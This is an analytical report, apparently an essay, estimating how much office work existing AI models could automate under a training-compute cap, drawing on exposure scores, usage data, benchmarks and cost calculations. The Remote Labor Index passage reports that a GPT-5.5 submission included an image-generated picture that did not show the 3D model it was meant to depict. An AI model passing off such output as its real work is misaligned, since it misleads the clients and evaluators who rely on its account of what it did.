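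*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates the number of agents from the supply of chips rather than by counting tokens. It multiplies the number of chips manufacturers could build from the memory shipped between 2025 and 2027 by the number of agents each chip can run. With the most capable models, the chips could support 30 to 170 million agents at a time. If those agents worked nonstop, 168 hours a week, they would supply the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If only a fifth of the chips did paid work for customers, a share that Li and Bye call conservative, the agents would supply the hours of 28 to 140 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

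Both calculations measure working time but not the quality of the work. Epoch AI warned that its 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because AI cannot yet do everything those jobs involve. If it could, existing and planned chips would be enough to replace much of a rich country's office workforce, though probably not much of the world's.

Companies may not be able to get all these chips. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, prices rise and companies give AI only the work where it saves them the most. Li and Bye also consider the opposite possibility, that manufacturers build more capacity than anyone wants to use.

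If every owner divided its chips as OpenAI did, the chips freed by a cap would provide a one-time 2.3-fold increase in inference capacity. That is less than one year's growth at the recent rate, so the treaty's limits on chip production would prevent more growth in capacity than the halt in training would provide. The effect of those limits would depend heavily on how negotiators wrote them. If owners could replace each old chip with a new one, swapping H200s for GB300s would multiply the number of agents by about 40.

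### What each kind of cap would hold still

The four ways of improving AI would be open to different degrees in the three cases.

| | Models-withdrawn | High-cap | Models-kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | Open, but governments lower the cap in response | Open, along with larger runs | Open under a bare cap, mostly closed by a research ban |
| Post-training for particular jobs | Open for models below the cap | Open | Open up to 10²³ FLOP |
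| More computing power per task | Open for models below the cap | Open | Open for users, with some research banned |
| More copies | Open, and small models are cheap to run | Open | Open, within any limits on chips |

In the models-withdrawn case, if training methods became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years to keep capability constant. If they became ten times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in less than a day. Governments could hardly enforce a cap that low, so capability would probably rise gradually even under the strictest proposal.

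"Today's capability" is not fixed in any of the three cases. It comes closest to being fixed in the models-kept case with a ban on algorithm research, because the best general model would stay roughly as it was when the treaty took effect. Users could still improve its work on particular tasks. If a new technique were worth 5 to 20 times the training compute, as in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, it would add the equivalent of 8 to 16 months of progress at Ho's tenfold rate. The remaining gains may be smaller, since the best agents already use many of these techniques.

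The improvement would also be uneven. A model could become much better at processing insurance claims, where a company has thousands of past cases and can check the answers, but barely better at running the company. Tests of today's models therefore probably understate what the same models could do after several years under a cap, especially in routine work with good records.

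## How much work is exposed to current AI

Existing and planned chips could run enough agents to match the working hours of a large office workforce, but those hours matter only if the agents can do the work. Economists usually estimate how much work AI could affect from task exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could in principle do or substantially speed up. Some estimates for office work reach 90%, but they can include tasks that AI only helps a person do faster, so they don't show that existing models could replace nearly every clerk.

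### How researchers calculate an exposure score

Researchers measure exposure by splitting each occupation into tasks, rating each task and adding up the weighted ratings. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) contains one of the most widely used sets of ratings. It covers 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O*NET, a US government database. Human raters, and separately GPT-4, judged whether AI would at least halve the time an average worker needs for a task while keeping the quality the same, meaning that whoever received the work would not notice or care that AI had helped.

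The raters chose between three ratings:

- E1: a language model alone could halve the time, as with translating a text.
- E2: the model would need added software, for example to search a company's own files.
- E0: neither would halve the time, as with repairing equipment.

An E1 task scores 1, an E2 task 0.5 and an E0 task 0, so the formula for an occupation is:

exposure = share of tasks rated E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks rated E2

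E2 tasks get half weight because someone must first invest in the extra software. Eloundou and colleagues also calculated a lower figure that leaves E2 tasks out and an upper figure that counts them in full. Tasks that O*NET lists as core to an occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones.

The table applies the formula to an imaginary insurance claims clerk. The tasks and ratings are illustrative.

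| Task | Rating | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters explaining decisions | E1 | 1 | 2 (core) | 2 |
| Check claims against policy records | E2 | 0.5 | 2 (core) | 1 |
| Enter details from scanned forms | E2 | 0.5 | 2 (core) | 1 |
| Interview claimants in person | E0 | 0 | 2 (core) | 0 |
| Translate letters | E1 | 1 | 1 (supplemental) | 1 |
| Inspect damaged goods | E0 | 0 | 1 (supplemental) | 0 |
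| Total | | | 10 | 5 |

The clerk's exposure is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. The lower figure is 30% and the upper figure is 70%, although the job and the AI are the same for all three figures.

In the human ratings, the average occupation scored 30%, with lower and upper figures of 14% and 46%. About 19% of American workers were in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed. Occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree averaged 47%, compared with 20% for those requiring a high school diploma. Eloundou and colleagues expected the economic effect of language models to keep growing even if developers stopped improving them immediately, partly because businesses would continue building software around them. The models-kept case would come close to testing that prediction.

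American exposure scores may not apply to other countries. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, rated tasks separately for 124 countries and found that exposure ranged from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Their figures cover all automation, including machines that use no AI, so they are not directly comparable with American figures for language models.

### What people already use AI for

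Exposure scores are predictions, and AI companies' usage records are one way to check them. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, used records from Anthropic, their employer and the maker of the Claude models. In theory, language models could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative support. Euronews (2026) reported 91.3% for management and 89% for legal work from the same study. But actual use covered only 33% of tasks in computing, where people use Claude most, and only a fraction of the theoretically exposed tasks in other occupations.

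The 94% is probably an upper figure that counts E2 tasks in full. In the human ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, no occupation scored above 84.4% when E2 tasks counted half, so a whole group of occupations could hardly average 94%. Counting E2 tasks in full raises the imaginary clerk's exposure from 50% to 70%.

Massenkoff and McCrory call their own measure observed exposure. A task counts only if it is rated E1 or E2 and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gets full weight if Claude does it with little human involvement, and half weight if a person and Claude do it together. They then average these weights, counting each task in proportion to the working time it takes.

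Suppose the insurer has Claude enter details from forms automatically, a task that takes a fifth of the clerk's day. The clerk spends another fifth writing letters with Claude's help, and no other task appears often enough to count. The clerk's observed exposure is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 30%.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, are in occupations with no observed exposure.

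The 75% figure for programmers counts a task for the whole occupation once Claude's records contain enough examples of it, even if most programmers still do it by hand. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers about which of their main tasks they used AI for. In most of the occupations and tasks where people used AI, fewer than half of the workers did. Observed exposure therefore overstates how much work AI does now. But it also leaves out work that people do with other companies' models, which lowers the figure.

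Claude's users differ from the workforce as well. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American employment, but *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that these occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use. A high score can mean that an occupation's tasks suit AI or that its workers like Claude. An occupation whose workers rarely use Claude will probably score too low.

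Conversations are also difficult to match to occupations, because the software that classifies them usually has no information about the user's job. A lawyer who asks for help with a contract may be counted as an editor. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers.

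Under a cap, how much AI use could still grow would depend on why observed exposure is lower than theoretical exposure. Use could keep growing for years with the same models where employers have been slow to adopt AI, but it would grow much less where the models do the task badly. Massenkoff and McCrory think there are cases of both. For example, they agree with the ratings that a language model could speed up authorising drug refills, but they have not seen anyone use Claude for it. They list legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checks among the possible obstacles to such uses.

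Bick and colleagues found that several sets of exposure scores explained between 7% and 44% of the variation in AI use across tasks. People used AI less for clerical work than the scores predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have modest technology skills or face rules on compliance and data privacy. An employer could overcome these obstacles without a better model, so under a cap, AI use could probably grow most in clerical work. But neither study measured how much of the gap comes from slow adoption and how much from the models' failures.

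### How much of a task people hand over

In a January report on the use of Claude, Anthropic (2026) separated automated conversations, in which the user hands over a task and mostly accepts the result, perhaps after giving some feedback, from collaborative ones, in which the user works through drafts with Claude or asks it to explain something. In November 2025, 52% of conversations in the chat product were collaborative and 45% were automated. The automated share was higher than in January 2025, when it was 41%, but it had not risen steadily, since it briefly exceeded the collaborative share in August.

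Businesses can also connect their own software directly to Claude, and about three quarters of this programmatic use was automated. Office and administrative tasks rose by three percentage points in three months to 13% of programmatic use, as companies had Claude sort emails, process invoices and schedule meetings. These companies were delegating tasks, but the records contain only single requests and answers, so they do not show whether Claude's output led to a decision without human judgment or was a draft for someone to check.

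The product can affect how much work people hand over to AI even when the model stays the same. In June, Anthropic compared its chat product and its office agent with Claude Code, an agent designed mainly for programming. When people produced a blog post or article with the first two products, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while Claude Code users typically wrote a single prompt. Claude Code users also gave the AI more freedom to decide how to do the work, even when Anthropic compared only conversations with the same model. People chose which product to use, so differences between users may explain part of the gap. But if the product explains much of the gap, companies could increase delegation under a cap by redesigning their products.

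The January report also adjusted exposure for how well Claude did the work. To estimate how much of the working day Claude could do successfully in each occupation, Anthropic multiplied its success rate on each task by the share of working time the task takes, then added up the results. Claude judged its own success, and users chose which tasks to give it, so the success rates are probably too high for work in general.

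This changed which occupations looked most exposed. Data entry workers scored among the highest, although people used Claude for only two of their nine tasks, because one of the two, reading documents and entering the data, takes most of their time. Microbiologists scored lower than a count of tasks would suggest. People used Claude for half of their tasks, but Claude cannot do the laboratory work that takes up much of their time. Anthropic concluded that even an occupation with 90% of its tasks covered might change little if Claude failed at an essential task or did not cover the most time-consuming ones.

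### What users say about their own jobs

Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users for the June report, asking what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. This is a stricter test than whether AI could halve the time a task takes. Users chose one of five bands, from almost none to nearly all. On average, their answers were higher than the observed exposure of their occupations but lower than the theoretical exposure. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

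These people know both their jobs and the AI, which makes their answers more informative than an outsider's rating. But about 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, and the sample excluded infrequent users, so it probably overstates what AI could do for the average worker. Those who used Claude in the most automated way reported the highest exposure. Anthropic could not tell whether handing over whole tasks had shown them what AI could do, or they handed tasks over because they already thought it could do them.

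People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers were judgment and knowledge of the situation. Experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. They may be defending their importance, or they may do parts of the job that beginners haven't noticed yet.

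Expectations differ much more between AI developers and the public. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of their current job AI could do by 2030. 5% of American workers expected it to do at least 80%, compared with more than half of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's staff do more of the work that AI is good at and see newer models, but they also have reasons to believe in their product. Both groups presumably assumed AI would keep improving, so neither figure is a forecast for a world with a training-compute cap.

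### Why an exposed worker may be hard to replace

An exposure score can overstate or understate how much work AI could take from people. It overstates the loss when AI only halves the time a task takes, because a person still does the rest. If 90% of office hours were exposed and AI halved the time those tasks took, it would save 45% of the hours, and an employer with a fixed amount of work would need 55 people instead of 100. Reading 90% exposure as 90% replacement would therefore overstate the loss by a factor of two. The loss might be smaller still if cheaper work led customers to ask for more of it.

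The size of this error depends on how far AI exceeds the threshold. An hour-long task would get the same rating whether AI cut it to half an hour or to two minutes. Eloundou and colleagues found that, in practice, the tasks that passed were usually ones where AI could do the core of the task or nearly all of it.

The ratings also predate current models, so they understate exposure. Eloundou and colleagues told their raters to assume a language model that could read no more than 2,000 words at a time and knew no facts from the past year unless someone supplied them. Current agents can search the web and work through long files, which means much of the software that E2 tasks required now exists. Counting E2 tasks in full would raise the average occupation's exposure from 30% to 46%, not including any E0 tasks that AI can now speed up. Observed exposure is also an underestimate, because it excludes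 E0 tasks even when people use Claude for them. This makes little difference so far, since only 3% of recorded use involved such tasks.

Task lists leave out much of what a job requires, which pushes the estimate up. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that dividing an occupation into tasks may miss skills that people need to do it competently. They write that their analysis would be "largely invalidated" if the division misrepresents how people work. Some ratings also assume that a person stays responsible. The raters' instructions classify prescribing allergy medication as E2 because AI can suggest a diagnosis and write the prescription, even though a human still has to make the final decision.

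AI can also create coordination work that older task lists don't include. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents. But some coordination exists only because several people share a job. If an agent handled a claim from start to finish, employees would not need to brief each other on it before going on holiday, so leaving out coordination may overstate exposure by less than it first appears.

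Exposure scores also ignore cost. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), language models or robots could do or speed up work that takes about 80% of American working hours, but robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of tasks. Exposure scores for physical work therefore greatly overstate how much of it employers would want to automate today. Cost is a smaller obstacle in office work, where AI can already be much cheaper than a person if it succeeds within a few attempts.

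Whether AI replaces a worker depends heavily on the tasks that remain. In a model by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), greater average exposure usually reduces demand for an occupation, as when automatic switching displaced telephone operators. If a technology affects only a few tasks, workers can use the time saved for the others, and demand for the occupation may fall less or even rise. Anthropic's January report estimated that Claude could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth if workers could partly make up for slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones. The estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points if the tasks depended more closely on one another, because the tasks AI could not speed up held back the rest.

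An employer could still replace most of the workers by reorganising the job. Suppose AI can do everything a claims clerk does except interview claimants, which takes a tenth of the day. The insurer could then have one clerk do the interviews for ten. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which collected interviews from 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. An exposure score treats each occupation's list of tasks as fixed, so it cannot predict when a company will do this. To do it safely, the insurer would need AI that finishes the other nine tenths of the job reliably without the clerks there to correct it.

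## How often AI completes whole pieces of work

In several tests, researchers give AI a complete piece of work and judge the result. These tests come closer to showing whether AI could, for example, finish an insurance claim without a clerk, which an exposure score cannot show. The best published scores range from about 85% on one test to about 16% on another, mostly because the work and the marking differ.

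### Written tasks from across the economy

The broadest test is MIT's *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). It covers 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the database behind most exposure scores, with up to two realistic examples of each. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would react, giving more than 60,000 ratings in total. A 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, though it only just meets the requirements. An 8 matches the work of an average employee, and a 9 is better than that.

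Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, just under 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Many of these models were small or old. The best models of mid-2024 gave usable answers to about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models had passed 70%. Even these models reached 80% only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

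Office and administrative tasks did slightly better than average, with 64% of answers usable, compared with 56% in business and finance and 50% in law. But these rates do not cover all the work in those fields. Mertens and colleagues first removed every task on which GPT-4 estimated that AI would save less than 10% of a person's time. They also put all the necessary information in the prompt and told the models to write no more than 700 words. A claims clerk usually has to find the policy and the earlier letters before writing anything. Neil Thompson, who led the research, calls getting AI from a test like this into a workplace a "last mile problem", according to Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?*

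Mertens and colleagues project that if AI keeps improving at its recent pace, it will give usable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They call this an upper bound, and a training-compute cap would make such rates less likely. Some of the improvement might still continue under a cap. Newer models did better than older ones of similar size on both short and long tasks, so size was not the only cause. Developers may have trained the newer models with more compute, which a cap would prevent, or with better methods and data, which might still be possible under a cap.

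### Professional documents

In GDPval, a test from OpenAI, AI mostly has to produce finished files, such as reports and spreadsheets. The test contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and they take a professional seven hours on average, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison of three such tests for Epoch AI. In one task, the supervisor of a private investigation firm has to turn two investigators' reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim. Experts in the field compare the AI's file with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

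When OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models compared, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons on a set of 220 tasks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 83.0% for that model. That spring, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI left GDPval out of its results for GPT-6 Astra in September, perhaps because the test had little room left to show improvement.

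A score of 84.9% means that experts preferred the professional's work about 15% of the time. A client might still have rejected some of the AI's other files, since a tie with a mediocre human report also counts towards the score. The tasks are also well defined, with a clear brief and only the files the AI needs. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks have become easier over time. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in early 2025, which a model can now look up.

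Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval that compares models with each other instead of with people. It gives them Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, with 1856. Under the standard Elo formula, Opus 5.5's 10-point lead over Kimi means it would win about 51% of their contests. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so either model could be better.

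The same formula gives Kimi about a 67% chance of beating Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. Kimi does this kind of work about as well as Opus 5.5, and nobody could recall downloaded copies of Kimi, which matters for proposals to withdraw existing models later. However, GDPval-AA can't show how either model compares with a professional, because it includes no human work. When Brand and Burnham reviewed it in February, it used only the 220 public tasks, and an AI model was the judge.

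### Freelance projects

AI scores much lower on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients on the website Upwork. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raise the average to 28.9 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

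*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The agents' most common failing was amateurish work, and over a third of the failed projects were incomplete. The successes were mostly in editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports, and looking up data.

By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1% for Fable 5, the figure first reported. In nine months, the models that a cap would have left in use became about six times as likely to complete one of these projects.

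Better models and changes to the test setup both contributed to the increase. The agents tested in July had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The spending limit also rose from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A company could make all of these changes under a training-compute cap. They probably explain only part of the increase, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than 4% even after the testers had extended the time limit and added software.

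Even the better work often fell short. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5's 3D model was malformed, and the attractive picture submitted with it came from an image generator and did not show the model.

The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI agent as the judge. It adjusted the judge until its total matched the human total on four earlier models, then gave it the work of two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25% and 8.33%. To notice the false bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which current agents do poorly. The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so rankings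 produced by an AI judge, such as GDPval-AA, may be sound. But a company that let one agent approve another's work could accept two or three times as much as its customers would.

### Results for the models of autumn 2026

The July leaderboard of the Remote Labor Index has no model newer than Fable 5, but other tests suggest that later models are much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of work across business applications, compared with 17.4% for Fable 5. Nobody can convert these scores into an automation rate for freelance projects, but 15.8% is probably too low for the best models available now.

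*Agents' Last Exam* contains 122 long professional tasks, such as converting a company's annual report into structured data or designing a circuit board. A program compares each result with a hidden reference answer. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon fully completed 45.9% of the tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6%. With credit for partly finished work, Gemini's average score was 77.4%, so many of its failures must have been close to complete. Someone who knew what was missing might have finished them quickly, but an organisation without such a person would have only the 45.9% that Gemini fully completed.

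OpenAI reports a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, about 17 points higher. The version of the test or the software around the model may explain the difference, so small gaps between models on different leaderboards mean little.

The best scores on work for banks, consultancies and law firms are higher. In February, the top model completed 30% of the tasks in APEX-Agents, which take an expert about two hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 75.5% in the autumn results on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, although Mercor had revised the test since February. APEX-Agents is messier than GDPval because its folders contain duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients. An AI model marks the answers, but it checks them against a list of specific facts, which is easier than judging a 3D model.

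AI agents scored much lower on insurance work when the evidence was incomplete. In an underwriting test also listed by Snorkel AI, the agent has to use scattered and partly missing records to decide whether and how to insure someone. The best model got 30.5% right on a single attempt. In a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, the best model scored 15.8%.

Harder tests exist, but they have less to do with ordinary office work. The best model scored 12% on a set of specialist tasks published in early November in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). The tasks cover fields such as chip design and quantitative trading and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance, so a model could fail nearly all of them and still handle most of an insurer's letters. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took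 the lead later in November.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, is best known for its time horizon measure, which rates AI by the length of the tasks it can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete over a hundred software tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. GPT-5's is about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

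The figure of 2 hours 17 minutes measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long GPT-5 runs. Agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete. GPT-5's success rate varies among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and gives mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help with the mixed third but not with the tasks it always fails.

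METR's estimates for newer models are very uncertain because its test has too few tasks that they fail. METR needs those failures to find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, and the newest models solve some of the hardest tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

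The results also depend on the method used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR changed its set of tasks in January, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting a statistical mistake later cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. These estimates can show that AI has improved a great deal, but not whether a model permitted under a compute cap could reliably do a week's work.

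Outside software, a task's length may be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some programming and digital art that would have taken a person hours. Mertens and colleagues found that success on their written tasks declined only gently with length. Based on the slopes they compare, making a task ten times longer would lower a 50% chance of success to about 43% in their data and to about 25% in METR's. They think the main reason for the difference is that METR's tasks mostly have a single correct outcome, while ordinary work can succeed in many ways.

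If this is right, people under a cap would keep whatever kinds of work the models were bad at, regardless of how long the tasks took. That could include five-minute jobs, while AI could do some of the longer ones.

### Why the scores differ so much

The main tests differ in several ways at once.

| Test | Typical work | What the AI receives | Who judges | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study | Written answer, usually 1 to 10 hours for a person | Everything, in the prompt | Workers with experience of the job | Just over 70% usable without edits (2025, 1.5-hour tasks) |
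| GDPval | Document or spreadsheet, 7 hours on average | Brief and the files it needs | Experts, blind, against a professional's work | 84.9% wins or ties (spring 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting or legal task, 2 hours on average | Needed files mixed with irrelevant ones | AI, with a list of facts | 75.5% (autumn 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long task in professional software | Brief, files and a computer | Program, against a hidden answer | 45.9% (autumn 2026) |
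| Remote Labor Index | Freelance project, 29 hours on average | Brief and the files it needs | Three people, against a professional's work | 15.8% (July 2026) |

The type of file probably explains most of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks mostly require text and Microsoft Office files. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so a large share of them involve video, 3D models, architecture and design. AI is generally weaker at these than at text, and the agents have to use graphical programs built for people. Brand and Burnham note that the agents also lacked some standard tools, such as Photoshop, which does not run on the test's Linux computers.

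The success rate also depends heavily on how strict the standard is. In the MIT study, the success rate for the same answers was 60% if they only had to be barely usable and 27% if they had to be better than an average worker's. A freelance project often consists of several files that must agree with one another, and one bad file can make the whole project fail. In early results, some projects failed because a house changed shape between views.

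The underwriting test suggests that missing context lowers scores, but missing context cannot explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, where the brief and files contain everything the agent needs. Project length does not explain them either, since the agents did no worse on longer projects.

Most of a claims office's work consists of letters, forms and tables, so its files are closer to those in GDPval. But claims arrive with missing documents that clerks have to ask for, so the context is closer to that of the underwriting test. All five tests leave out such conversations. In each, the AI gets one set of instructions and is graded on one set of results, without a customer who changes their mind or a manager who explains an unwritten rule. So the 85% on GDPval probably overstates how well AI would do in a claims office without clerks, while the 16% on the Remote Labor Index probably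 understates it, because that test includes animation, which few claims require.

### What an accepted result costs

A test score becomes a business decision once the buyer compares the cost of trying AI with the price of a person. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and evaluators accepted 15.8% of the results. The cost of each accepted project was therefore up to:

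$150 ÷ 0.158 = about $950

The 240 projects cost their original clients $143,991, or about $600 each. An accepted result from Fable 5 could cost up to $950, more than the average freelancer's price, even before anyone had checked the work. This is a maximum because most projects finished without reaching the spending limit. Opus 4.8 had a limit of $50 and a success rate of 8.33%, so an accepted result could cost up to $600, about the same as a freelancer. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 but could cost more for each one.

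A buyer also has to pay a freelancer for every project on which the AI fails. The table compares four ways of getting 1,000 projects done, assuming that a freelancer charges $600 per project, each AI attempt costs the full $150, and checking is free.

| Approach | AI attempts | Accepted | Cost of AI | Cost of freelancers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers do everything | 0 | 0 | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
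| AI tries every project first | 1,000 | 158 | $150,000 | $505,200 | $655,200 |
| AI tries 200 that suit it, and 60% succeed | 200 | 120 | $30,000 | $528,000 | $558,000 |
| Buyer somehow picks only the 158 successes | 158 | 158 | $23,700 | $505,200 | $528,900 |

Trying AI on every project raises the total cost by 9%. Sending it only suitable projects, such as audio editing and written reports, cuts the cost of an accepted result to $250 and the total cost by 7%. This assumes that AI succeeds on 60% of these projects, an illustrative figure because the testers have not published success rates for each kind of project. Even a buyer who knew in advance which projects AI would complete would save only 12%, because freelancers would still do 842 of the projects.

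Selective buyers also spend less on inspection for each project that passes. If inspecting each result costs $25, a buyer who tries AI on all 1,000 projects pays $25,000, or about $158 per passing project. A buyer who tries it on only the 200 suitable projects pays $5,000, or about $42 per passing project. A buyer who skips inspection saves this money but has to deliver whatever the AI produced.

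Cheap projects are harder to automate profitably at these prices. AI is worth trying when its chance of success is higher than the cost of an attempt divided by the freelancer's price. If an attempt costs $150, the AI has to succeed more than 25% of the time on a $600 project and more than 75% of the time on a $200 project. Half the projects cost $200 or less.

Inference would probably keep getting cheaper under a cap, even if the models stayed the same. If prices fell by 80%, a $150 attempt would cost $30, and an accepted result from Fable 5 would cost about $190. Trying AI first on all 1,000 projects would then cost $535,200 in total, less than going straight to freelancers. With the same success rate, though, people would still do 84% of the projects, so cheaper inference alone would not shift most of this work to AI.

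## Whether office work would be automated if AI progress stopped

Test scores measure models soon after their release. During a long halt, companies would have years to adapt those models to their own work, and people who know AI well disagree about how much office work this would automate.

In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken said they expected AI to take over white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress totally stalled. Bricken argued that because the work is very valuable and data on each job is fairly easy to collect, companies would automate it even if they had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas added that the cost would be trivial compared with the salaries for that work.

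The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, disagreed in an essay that June, writing that less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away if AI progress stopped (Patel, 2025). He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast, and he rated them five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He blamed the models' lack of continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. A human editor improves by noticing what the audience and the boss like, but a model starts every session with the abilities it had on release. Patel compared working with such a model to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, then sending them away and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

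The two claims differ less than they seem to. Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about jobs, and a company can automate many tasks without cutting a job. Patel's ceiling is also high, since it would mean the loss of nearly 25 million jobs among America's 100 million knowledge workers.

### How much new training the claim needs

Douglas used "stall" to mean that researchers would stop finding better algorithms. He still expected developers to train models on new data, and he talked about what would become possible "if you could pre-train on every screen in America". A training-compute cap might not allow that much training.

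The post-training limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow a model with 100 billion parameters to be trained on about 700,000 person-days of work. America's knowledge workers produce that much in just over three minutes. Training the model on one full day of their work would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 140 times the treaty's limit but well within a high cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Bricken's version, in which developers teach a model one task at a time, fits much better within the treaty's limit, because training on one employer's records would not use it up. Whether developers could repeat this for hundreds of occupations depends on whether several training runs on one model count separately, which the drafters left open.

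### Whether training can replace experience

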